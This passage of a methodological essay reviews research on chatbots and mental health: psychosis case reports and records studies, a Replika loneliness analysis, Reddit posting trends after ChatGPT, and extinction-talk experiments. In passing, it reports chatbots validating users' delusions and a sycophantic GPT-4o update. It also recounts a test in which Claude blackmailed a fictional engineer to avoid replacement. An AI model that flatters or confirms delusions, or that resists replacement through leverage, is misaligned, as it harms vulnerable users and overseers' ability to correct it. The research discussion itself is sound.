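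One good case report is enough to show that something happens. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department during a manic episode brought on by drugs. Shah and Morrin had extracts from his conversations, in which the chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice, so readers don't have to rely on his memory of what it wrote. They judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. The extracts show that a chatbot can agree with a delusional person, but not that the man would have been less ill without it.

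A larger set of accounts can show which features recur. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians working in pairs judged that 102 of the 185 (55.1%) clearly described delusions. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the beliefs, and the most common theme was that the AI was conscious.

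The 55.1% comes from a group that people join because something went wrong, so its bias is in the opposite direction from that of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. The clinicians also found delusions hard to recognise in short written accounts. The pairs agreed on 70.8% of the reports (kappa 0.52) before a third rater settled their disagreements.

Second-hand accounts from relatives and friends mentioned isolation more often than first-hand accounts, by 54 percentage points, and loss of insight (the ability to recognise that one is ill) more often by 38 points. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it and so leave it out of their own accounts, or that relatives may write mainly about the most severe cases. All four reports of suicide were necessarily second-hand. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves, which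 probably prompted some reports that relatives would not have volunteered.

Among the 86 accounts that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and flatter users, and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations. Morrin and colleagues mention both as possible explanations, along with growth in chatbot use. The group also began collecting reports in August 2025, when events from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds. The timing is a good reason to test whether sycophancy and memory make delusions worse, but it is weak evidence that they do.

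Medical records depend less on who chooses to come forward, because the researcher starts with every patient a service has treated. Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. PsyPost reports that the search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences, 11 of whom had worsened delusions.

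A larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* by Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, followed in October 2026. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients diagnosed with psychosis whose notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse, or 0.013% of everyone in the search. The Danish figure for worsened delusions, 11 in 54,000, is about 0.02%.

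Both percentages probably underestimate how many patients had such an experience, because clinicians may not ask about chatbots and patients may not mention them. Bergson and colleagues say that their result "converges with" OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The similarity means little, because their result is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates are shares of weekly users and their messages, and most of those users are not psychiatric patients.

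The records also bear on a rival explanation, that chatbots contribute only the subject matter of a delusion. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that for over a century people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions. On this view, patients who might once have believed that a radio was sending them messages now believe it of a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues found another 28 patients whose delusions featured AI although their notes recorded no chatbot use, so AI can enter a delusion without any conversation. The rival explanation doesn't account for the first 28, whose clinicians recorded that using a chatbot made their illness worse, but the clinicians could have been wrong about the cause. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) therefore uses the term "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open.

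The American researchers also sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's role. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18, become the object of the delusion in six, and set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. This gives some support to Østergaard's original idea that the danger is mainly to people already prone to psychosis, although a clinician's note may not show whether symptoms began before the chatbot use. Dated conversations would be better evidence, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses them.

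The records also suggested a link between harm and first psychotic episodes, which the earlier accounts had not brought out. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 17 were in their first episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. However, clinicians meeting a patient for the first time usually ask what has changed lately, so they may be more likely to record a new chatbot habit. Asking every psychiatric patient about AI at every visit, as the researchers recommend, would make it easier to tell which explanation is right.

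## Estimating effects from changes in what people write

Many Reddit users have years of dated posts from before they first mentioned a chatbot, so a researcher can compare what they wrote before and after they started using one. Psychiatric notes are less suited to this comparison because they usually mention a chatbot only after something has gone wrong. People's writing changes for many reasons, so the researcher also needs to know how the writing of similar people who didn't start using a chatbot changed over the same period. The usual approach is to find those people by matching, then compare the changes in the two groups with difference-in-differences.

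### Two methods and a false effect

Suppose a researcher counts the lonely-sounding posts by people who start using a companion chatbot, in the year before they start and the year after. The researcher does the same for other people on the platform over the same two years.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 1.6% | 2.2% | +0.6 points |
| Other people | 1.1% | 1.2% | +0.1 points |

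The difference-in-differences is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points. The researcher treats the other people's 0.1 as the change chatbot users would have had anyway, and attributes the remaining 0.5 to the chatbot. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption.

Now suppose that the chatbot affects nobody. Among people going through a breakup, the share of lonely posts rises from 2% to 3% whether or not they use a chatbot, and among everybody else it stays at 1%. If 60% of the chatbot users and 10% of the other people are going through a breakup, the shares exactly match the table. The whole 0.5 points comes from breakups being more common among chatbot users.

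Matching removes this error by comparing similar people. Among people who had a breakup, chatbot users and others both rose by one point, so the difference is zero. It is also zero among people who didn't have one. Real studies have to match people on hundreds of traits, and few people have an exact match. Researchers therefore usually train a model to estimate, from each person's earlier behaviour, the probability that they would be in the chatbot group. This probability is called the propensity score. Researchers then sort people with similar scores into groups, called strata, and compare chatbot users with others within each stratum.

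Matching can only use what the researcher can see. If people told their friends about the breakup but never mentioned it on Reddit, the false 0.5 points would remain.

### How the Replika study worked

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues used both methods in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* to study Replika users. They started with 47,923 posts that 10,643 people wrote on the forum r/replika between January 2023 and February 2025. They identified 3,451 users by looking for phrases that showed somebody was using the app, all of which contained "my Replika" or "my Rep". For each user, they collected everything the person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums.

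Yuan and colleagues compared the Replika users with three other groups. Users of forums about ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude show what happens to people who take up a general chatbot, and users of forums about Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant do the same for voice assistants. The third group had posted in r/aww (cute animals) or r/movies but not in the AI forums. This group had no event to measure from, so each member was given a pretend starting date, drawn so that the dates were spread like those of the Replika users.

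They matched people on how much they posted, their 500 most common words, the psychological categories those words fall into, and how much they had previously expressed loneliness, grief, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. After matching, 1,984 of the 3,451 Replika users remained. Methods like this drop people who have too few counterparts in the comparison group, so the results probably apply least to the Replika users who differed most from other people on Reddit.

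To measure loneliness, the researchers trained a classifier on labelled posts from r/lonely and calculated the share of each person's posts and comments that it flagged. They took classifiers for the other conditions from earlier research, which had trained them on forums such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch. They then analysed the results in two ways. One was an average effect, which compares the two groups proportionally within strata. The other was a regression on daily data, which in simplified form is:

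share of lonely posts = group + period + (group × period) + day + stratum

"Group" is whether the person used Replika, and "period" is whether the day falls before or after the starting date. The group × period term is the difference-in-differences. These are the results against two of the comparison groups, with asterisks on those that chance could easily explain:

| Language of | Average effect, against voice-assistant users | Regression, against voice-assistant users | Average effect, against r/aww and r/movies users | Regression, against r/aww and r/movies users |
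|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +106% | +0.58 | +63% | +0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +28% | +0.95 | +38% | +0.61 |
| Depression | −5%* | +1.83 | +15% | +1.67 |
| Stress | −1%* | +1.35 | +10% | +2.12 |
| Anxiety | −20% | +0.28* | +10%* | +0.54 |

Compared with users of chatbot forums, the average effect for loneliness was 91% and the regression estimate was 0.58. Depression language was 6.36% higher. The paper's text lists this increase as 3.05%, but its table shows that 3.05 is the t-statistic, a measure of how clearly a difference stands out from chance.

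### Why 106% and 0.58 can describe the same change

The paper puts a percent sign on both the average effect and the regression figure, but the first is a ratio and the second is a number of percentage points. It gives a regression result of 149% for a readability index whose average effect was under 5%, which makes sense only if the regression figures are raw coefficients multiplied by 100. The 0.58 for loneliness then means about six more flagged posts per thousand.

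Lonely posts are rare, so a few more of them make a large proportional difference. Suppose 1% of posts in both groups sounded lonely beforehand, and afterwards the share was 1.03% among Replika users and 0.53% among the comparison users. The Replika users' share would then be 94% higher, but the difference would be only half a percentage point. Seeing only the 94% makes the change look much larger. A standard measure of effect size, which divides a difference by how much people normally vary, was 0.19 for loneliness against voice-assistant users and 0.14 against r/aww and r/movies users. Both are small by the usual rule of thumb.

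The two analyses also give different results in places. Compared with voice-assistant users, depression language was slightly lower by the average effect but clearly higher by the regression. This may be because the regression has a term for each stratum but not for each person. If distressed people post on more days after they join the forum, they may count for more in the daily data, and this change in who is posting would look like a change in what individuals write.

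### Did the Replika users become lonelier?

The invented shares of 1.03% and 0.53% follow the pattern in the study's table, which apparently lists each group's change as a proportion of its starting level. Loneliness language rose by only about 3% among Replika users, but fell by about 47% among the voice-assistant users and 30% among the r/aww and r/movies users. Nearly all of the estimated effect on loneliness language therefore comes from the declines in these two comparison groups. Suicidal language changed more among Replika users, rising by about 12%, and fell by 10% and 17% in the comparison groups.

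A difference-in-differences estimate can legitimately come from a decline in the comparison group. If loneliness language was falling across Reddit, perhaps as the pandemic receded, then Replika users missed an improvement that everyone else had. But matching can produce the same pattern through regression to the mean. Suppose people on the Alexa forum normally write 0.5% lonely posts and people on the Replika forum normally write 1%. A researcher who wants Alexa users that resemble Replika users will pick those who wrote 1% that year, many of whom were having an unusually bad year. The next year they go back to 0.5%, while the Replika users stay at 1%. The estimated average effect would be a 100% increase in lonely posts even if Replika did nothing.

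An easy check would be to look at the comparison users that matching left out. If their loneliness language also declined, the decline was general, which supports the causal interpretation. If it declined only among the matched users, regression to the mean is the better explanation.

### Posting about Replika is not the same as starting to use it

The study treats a person's first post in a Replika forum as their starting date. Somebody could use the app for a year before posting about it, in which case they were already using it during much of the "before" period. People also join forums when they have something to say. If an existing user first posted during the February 2023 outcry over the loss of erotic roleplay, the study measures what happened after the company changed their companion, not what happened after they started using it.

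People may also take up the app because they are already in trouble. Aalto University's press release for the study, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, notes that interviewees often turned to companions when they were lonely, grieving or going through a relationship breakdown. 404 Media reported on an earlier survey of Replika users. Almost all were lonely, nearly half severely so, and the researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness had drawn them to the app. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship.

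Matching on a year of earlier language only partly deals with this. Suppose two people each wrote 12 lonely posts last year, but one wrote one a month while the other wrote all 12 in December after a divorce. The model treats them as alike because their averages are the same, although only the second is in a crisis and likely to download Replika in January. Her posts may stay bleak for months whether or not she uses the app.

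Yuan and colleagues checked for these differences by plotting each group's language over the year before and judging by eye that the lines moved together. They smoothed the lines first, which could make a sharp worsening in the last few weeks hard to see. A better check would be to pretend that each person's first post came six months earlier and rerun the analysis on only the months before the real date. If loneliness language already appeared to rise relative to the comparison users, we couldn't credit the later rise to Replika.

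Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to come first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, questioning them four times according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. On a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use did predict more isolation. The broad measure is more stable, so the evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. Some of the gap between Replika users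 and others probably exists because lonelier people chose Replika.

### Lonely words and lonely people

Even if the timing were right, the study measures language, and the classifier may respond more to a post's subject than to its author's feelings. It learned from r/lonely by counting words and short phrases, so it presumably gives weight to phrases about friends, talking to someone or being alone. For example, one person might write "I have nobody to talk to at night" and another "my Replika is always there when I have nobody to talk to at night". The second post shares most of its words with the first, but it might come from a person who feels much better than they used to.

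The researchers appear to have counted posts in the Replika forums themselves, since they collected each person's entire Reddit timeline and mention no step that removed those forums. By definition, nobody posted there before their starting date, so only the "after" year can include such posts. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of a person's ordinary posts as lonely, both before and after the starting date. If one in ten of their later posts is in a Replika forum, and the classifier flags 7% of those, the overall share rises from 1% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 7% = 1.6%. That 0.6-point rise is about the size of the published effect, although nothing the person writes elsewhere has changed. Comparing them with ChatGPT users wouldn't correct for this, because people in r/ChatGPT mostly write about other things.

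Loneliness language among these users barely rose. If the data include their posts in the Replika forums, it may have fallen in the rest of their writing. Repeating the analysis without the seven forums would show whether it did, and would require no new data.

The measure could also err in the opposite direction. Someone who now tells Replika about a miserable evening has less reason to post about it on Reddit, so their posts could sound more cheerful even if they feel just as bad.

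Testing whether language tracks feeling requires posts and questionnaire answers from the same people. *Head versus heart* used 3.4 million Facebook posts from 2,986 people who had also answered surveys on loneliness and depression. Loneliness and depression were both associated with more talk of sickness, pain and negative emotion, and less of relationships and activities. Because their language overlapped so heavily, a rise in a language-based loneliness score may partly be a rise in depression, and separate scores for the two aren't independent findings. The survey answers came from a single point in time, so they can show that lonelier people write differently, but not that a person's writing changes when they become lonelier, as a before-and-after study would need to assume.

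For *Analyzing Trends of Loneliness Through Large-Scale Analysis of Social Media Postings* (2020), Mazuz and Yom-Tov asked seven online workers to read 236 posts from Reddit's loneliness forum and fill in a loneliness questionnaire for each one as if they had written it. They trained a model on the answers and applied it to the whole forum. The resulting score measures how lonely an author sounds to a stranger, but it can't confirm how the author felt.

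Yuan had used similar classifiers before. *Mental Health Coping Stories on Social Media* (2023) found that people who replied to tweets about coping with suicidal thoughts went on to use language that showed less stress and depression than that of matched users who hadn't replied. According to the paper, the symptom measures needed more clinical validation. In the later Replika study, the researchers described the measures as validated for research on populations, but warned that they are unfit for judging individuals and may miss distress in marginalised groups.

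Studies that ask people directly how they feel have mixed results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found in experiments that a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and its longitudinal study also found a reduction. *Living with AI Companions* found no direct link between use at the start of the year and well-being at the end, after accounting for earlier well-being and later use. Sustained use predicted slightly lower well-being. These findings don't refute the Replika study, because a user's loneliness could fall after each conversation and still be no lower at the end of the year. But they make it harder to read a doubling of loneliness language as evidence that loneliness itself doubled.

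### The case for the researchers' reading

Yuan and colleagues have some good answers to these doubts. They matched people on earlier loneliness and depression language, so they didn't simply compare lonely people with cheerful ones. Loneliness language was also higher against all three comparison groups, so a peculiarity of one forum is unlikely to have produced the result. But the main problems remain, because late starting dates, crises just before the first post and the extra Replika posts would affect all three comparisons in the same way.

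They also interviewed 18 American users of companion apps, chosen from 573 people who responded through Reddit and Facebook groups. One used a fictional character to rehearse a conversation with a friend. Another no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." The researchers suggest that an always-available companion makes human company seem like hard work by comparison, which could explain a rise in loneliness. The interviews make that mechanism believable, and one person's account of withdrawing is better evidence of withdrawal than a change in word counts. But the interviewees weren't the people whose posts the researchers had analysed, and could have been wrong about the cause. The researchers gave the interviewees a short loneliness questionnaire. With their permission, the team could also have run the classifier on their Reddit posts and compared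 the scores. Doing this with more people would test the whole method.

The paper says that an observational study "cannot establish a *true causality*" and names life events and offline changes as factors it could have missed. It also argues that randomly assigning people to use a companion would be neither practical nor ethical, although other researchers have since run the 21-day randomised trial described earlier. Aalto University called the study one of the first causal examinations of its kind, and quoted one of the researchers as saying that we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us.

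The OECD's incident monitor left out the Replika study's caution, as it did with the Danish study of psychiatric patients. *Study Links Prolonged Use of AI Chatbot Replika to Increased Anxiety* (2026) records the harm as "realized (not just potential)". Anxiety, its headline finding, is the weakest of the five in the table. Anxiety language was 20% lower among Replika users than among voice-assistant users, and the average effect against the r/aww and r/movies users could have been due to chance.

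The increase in suicidal language deserves more attention than the loneliness result because it occurred among the Replika users themselves. It is a reason to read individual posts outside the Replika forums to see what people were writing about.

### Did people stop asking strangers for help?

Ibrahim and Zaki counted Reddit posts to find out whether people asked fewer questions there once ChatGPT could answer them. The outcome they studied is itself a kind of talk, so they didn't have to infer feelings from words.

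They compared 26 communities that give practical information, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities of similar size, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants, where people mostly share projects and photos. They counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and from December 2022 to May 2023, the first six months after ChatGPT's launch. Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so the data show no clear change but rule out a large decline.

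They also looked at 29 communities for emotional support, such as r/GriefSupport, and six for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations. Posts in the curiosity communities fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities, a drop that would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries. Chatbots are good at answering such questions, so people may have taken them to ChatGPT instead.

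To test this, Ibrahim and Zaki reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had launched on each of 66 earlier dates. The true effect at those dates is zero, so any effect they estimated there comes from communities that were already growing or shrinking at different rates.

| Type of community | Change at the real launch | Average change at 66 pretend launches | Range at pretend launches |
|---|---|---|---|
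| Practical information | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12% to +10% |
| Emotional support | −1.8% | +11.0% | −17% to +27% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −17.9% | −25% to −10% |

Curiosity communities had been losing about 18% of their posts a year for at least five years before the launch, and they continued to lose posts at the same rate afterward. Without the pretend launches, the decline would have looked like strong evidence of an effect.

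Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that every estimate matches its earlier trend. That fits the curiosity and informational communities well, but it's less convincing for the support communities, which had been growing by an average of 11% a year relative to the hobby ones and then stopped. The reasoning used to rule out an effect of ChatGPT on the curiosity communities would suggest a slowdown here. There may well not have been one, because the support communities' growth had swung widely from year to year, and the figure at the real launch falls within the range of those for the pretend launches. Ibrahim and Zaki draw no conclusions from comparing support with informational communities, because the two were drifting apart so quickly.

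The pretend launches also suggest that the interval for the informational communities is somewhat too narrow. If the spread of the pretend-launch estimates is a better guide to the uncertainty than the standard error, the data would rule out only declines larger than about 7%. The researchers warn against using the spread this way because the 66 periods overlap, so the 7% figure is rough.

### The earlier estimates

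Earlier estimates ranged from a 25% fall to a slight rise. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared the programming site Stack Overflow with other websites and found a 25% fall. Xue and colleagues (2026) found a 14% fall on the same site, after reporting 2.6% in a 2023 conference version. Gao and Hahn (2025) compared 17 Reddit advice communities with the same communities a year earlier and found a fall of about 8.3%. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers, and Koonchanok (2026) found none in a community for students preparing for tests.

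Ibrahim and Zaki disagree most directly with Gao and Hahn, who studied the same platform and also looked one year ahead. Comparing a community with itself a year earlier can't separate ChatGPT's effect from a decline that was already under way. If a community normally loses 8% of its posts a year, this method will produce an 8% effect for anything that launches. The two studies also used different communities, which could explain part of the disagreement.

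The Reddit researchers have a weaker case against the Stack Overflow estimates. They showed that communities on Reddit drift apart, which doesn't prove that drift produced a 25% fall on Stack Overflow. Programming questions often have one correct answer that a chatbot can supply, and Stack Overflow's strict posting rules may push people towards chatbots. They accept that both results could be right.

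A more serious objection is that ChatGPT may also have reduced posting in the hobby communities, since someone whose houseplant is dying can ask it for help too. If ChatGPT reduced posts by 5% in both hobby and informational communities, the difference-in-differences estimate would be zero. Ibrahim and Zaki chose hobby communities where people have less use for a chatbot, and a large decline would still show up if it was uneven. But the method measures only how much more the informational communities lost. A count of posts also cannot show whether the same people are asking. ChatGPT might have replaced some posts asking easy questions while helping other people write posts they would not otherwise have written.

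### Could AI-written posts be hiding a decline?

Steady post counts would also be misleading if people left and machine-written posts replaced theirs. Ibrahim and Zaki's lower limit was a 3.4% fall, while Gao and Hahn found an 8.3% fall. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that, to account for this difference, the machine-written share of posts would have to have grown by 5.1 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones.

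They then scored 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25 with an AI-text detector. They compared average scores between the periods instead of labelling individual posts, so if the detector always scores some writers too high, that error would cancel out. To convert scores into shares of posts, they had four language models write versions of 300 real posts from before ChatGPT. GPT-4o's versions scored 2.48 units higher than the human ones. Between the two periods, the informational communities' average rose by 0.053 units relative to the hobby communities', so the extra machine-written share is 0.053 ÷ 2.48, or 2.1%. For GLM-5.2, the hardest model to detect, the gap was 1.56 units, which gives 3.4%.

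Both figures are below 5.1%, so machine-written posts probably aren't hiding a decline of 8.3%. The evidence is not conclusive, because the confidence intervals for three of the four models extend above 5.1%. The detector also couldn't score posts under 200 characters, and when the researchers kept only posts of at least 500 characters, the estimates rose to between 3.5% and 5.6%. Finally, the scores come from 2024–25, whereas the 5.1% threshold comes from the first six months after the launch, when there were presumably fewer machine-written posts.

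They also compared post counts in 2021–22 with those in 2024–25, when far more people were using AI. Posts in informational communities had risen by 24% relative to hobby ones. They don't attribute this rise to ChatGPT, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and introduced AI summaries in its search results that May, and both may have changed how many people reach Reddit. To produce the rise despite even an 8.3% underlying decline, machine-written posts and new visitors from search would together have had to add about a third to the number of posts.

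Machines could be answering questions that people still write themselves, so the researchers also scored 223,775 comments. A second detector, more accurate on short texts, found no extra machine-written replies in the informational communities. It could recognise replies by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but not reliably those by DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2, so it may have missed replies from models like these.

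## When the talk itself has effects

Researchers usually treat a post about AI as evidence of something else, such as its author's loneliness or a forum's rules, but talk can also have effects of its own. News of a suicide that followed long conversations with a chatbot may lead parents to check a child's phone, and a warning about extinction may change what a parliament debates. Language models learn from public text, so stories about murderous computers could influence how a later chatbot behaves.

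### How talk could change opinion, money and policy

When the news covers a subject heavily, people come to think it is important, whatever they think should be done about it. Media researchers call this mechanism agenda-setting. Guber and Bosso (2012) begin *Issue Framing, Agenda Setting, and Environmental Discourse* with the journalist Walter Lippmann, who proposed in 1922 that people form a "picture of the world outside". Most people have never visited an AI laboratory, so most of their picture of one comes from the media. Framing, unlike agenda-setting, affects how people judge a subject they are already paying attention to.

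Google searches give some evidence of agenda-setting. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the much-publicised extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand stricter rules on AI. Heavy coverage doesn't always make a subject a priority. In June 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT had multiplied the number of articles on AI, the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

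Talk can also work through expectations. If investors believe that AI will soon do most office work, they fund the companies trying to build it, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. If students believe the same forecast, they may avoid accountancy, and a shortage of accountants could follow even if the software never becomes good enough to do the work. In the Seismic survey, 60% of students worried that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, but that doesn't show that any of them changed course. To find out, a researcher would need enrolment records and a way to separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the job market, which students can see for themselves.

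Some people design their talk to change policy. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on a test in which the company's chatbot, Claude, blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The test was meant to give the team something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The quote is good evidence of the researchers' intent, but it doesn't show how policymakers responded. To find out, one could search bills and hearing transcripts for mentions of the test, then ask officials what they had planned before they heard of it.

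### Nuclear power and the problem of parallel trends

News and public opinion often move together, but this does not show that the news moved the public. *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, treats the two as "parallel systems of constructing meaning". Journalists form their interpretation of nuclear power through their sources and professional habits. Other people form theirs through the news, conversation, experience and what they already believe. Each group can influence the other, and both react to the same events.

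After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, for example, journalists wrote about nuclear power mainly as a runaway technology or a failure of public accountability, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. *Time* put the reactor on its cover under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". A fall in public support alongside this coverage wouldn't show that the coverage caused it, because the accident would have frightened people however journalists described it. Support had also begun to decline before the accident, and it recovered somewhat when the burst of publicity ended. Gamson and Modigliani concluded that media discourse is essential context for understanding opinion, which is a weaker claim than that it causes opinion.

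Researchers studying AI face the same difficulty. Support for AI development fell after April 2025 among the Americans in Jones's daily survey, and critical stories about chatbots were common in the same period. Journalists and respondents were using the same products and hearing about the same layoffs, so both could have become gloomier without either influencing the other.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

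In spring 2023, prominent researchers and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction. Critics replied that such warnings were harmful. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. A UK House of Lords committee also considered the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

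Critics argue that because people's attention, legislators' time and public money are limited, talk of extinction leaves less of each for problems such as biased software and lost jobs. The weak point is the assumption that the attention would otherwise have gone to those problems. People who read about extinction might otherwise have read about football, or reading about one danger of AI might make them curious about the others.

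Another version of the argument is that extinction talk could attract investment by making AI sound immensely powerful, and so speed up the harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. The paper grants that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and recommend that companies regulate themselves, but it questions whether talk of existential risk made those executives prominent.

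#### Looking for distraction in the record

If talk of extinction had drawn attention away from AI's present harms, signs of this should have appeared after spring 2023. An analysis posted online late that year covered possible signs in policy, grants, Google searches and the number of people following critics of present-day AI on Twitter. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. The critics gained followers at least as fast as before. However, three of the four discussions of risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November were about catastrophic risks. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were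 better placed to deal with other risks.

The analysis also included a regression on searches from January 2022 onwards, adjusting for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk were one standard deviation higher, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League were 0.3 standard deviations higher and searches for copyright were 0.3 lower. Most other topics showed no clear relationship. The copyright result is the only notable sign of distraction, and it is weak. Copyright searches probably follow lawsuits, whose timing doesn't depend on talk about existential risk, and they rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring.

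None of this evidence has a comparison group. Interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT's launch, so grants and searches related to present harms could have risen and still been lower than they would have been without the extinction warnings. But the evidence makes it implausible that attention to present harms collapsed. A better test would compare countries where the warnings got heavy coverage with similar countries where they got little.

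#### Testing it on individuals

Randomised experiments avoid the comparison problem. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

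Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 preregistered hypotheses, so a few results would look significant by chance. An asterisk marks results that were no longer significant at the 5% level after correcting for this.

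| Rating | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

The extinction headlines made people take extinction somewhat more seriously. Five of the six results for immediate harms also rose, though mostly by too little to distinguish from chance. The sixth, for the impact of immediate harms, fell by 0.42 in May and only just missed significance after the correction. The drop did not recur in June, when the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a drop that large. The two experiments differed, however. Half of the May participants were British, and each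 person in May rated only one randomly chosen statement of each type, whereas those in June rated them all.

The strongest objection to the experiments is that their rating scales don't require trade-offs. The critics' argument is about limited resources, such as attention and money, but someone can rate both extinction and bias at 9 out of 10 without giving anything up. A closer test would give people a fixed budget to divide among AI problems, or ask which one they would write to a representative about. The first two experiments did include a ranking and a petition, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings. The exposure was also small, since participants saw only five headlines and answered questions immediately afterward. Most had presumably already heard about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more talk, not of the years of talk before it.

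Hoes and Gilardi also emphasise that people worry more about immediate harms than about extinction. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely and more within AI's capability, which is unsurprising since some are already happening, but they rated the impact of immediate harms and extinction about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes carefully states the main finding that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

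Some evidence suggests that imagining unfamiliar futures widens concern. For *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers asked people which harms medical AI might cause and sorted the answers into 17 types. People who had read no stories mostly named damage to health, loss of services and loss of privacy. Those who had read speculative stories named a wider range, and those who had also discussed them named the widest, including political harms and violence that no other group mentioned. The spread of answers, measured by Shannon entropy, rose from 2.3 to 2.9 to 3.7 across the three groups. This is about as varied as answers spread evenly over 5, 8 and 13 types of harm. The stories were about medicine, not extinction, and people who name more harms tend to cover more types. Still, a strict competition for attention would have produced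 the opposite result.

These experiments tell us little about legislators or foundations, whose time and money really are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Zurich result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The distraction claim is therefore probably false about what individuals worry about, but still unsettled for institutions.

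### How far a frame moves people

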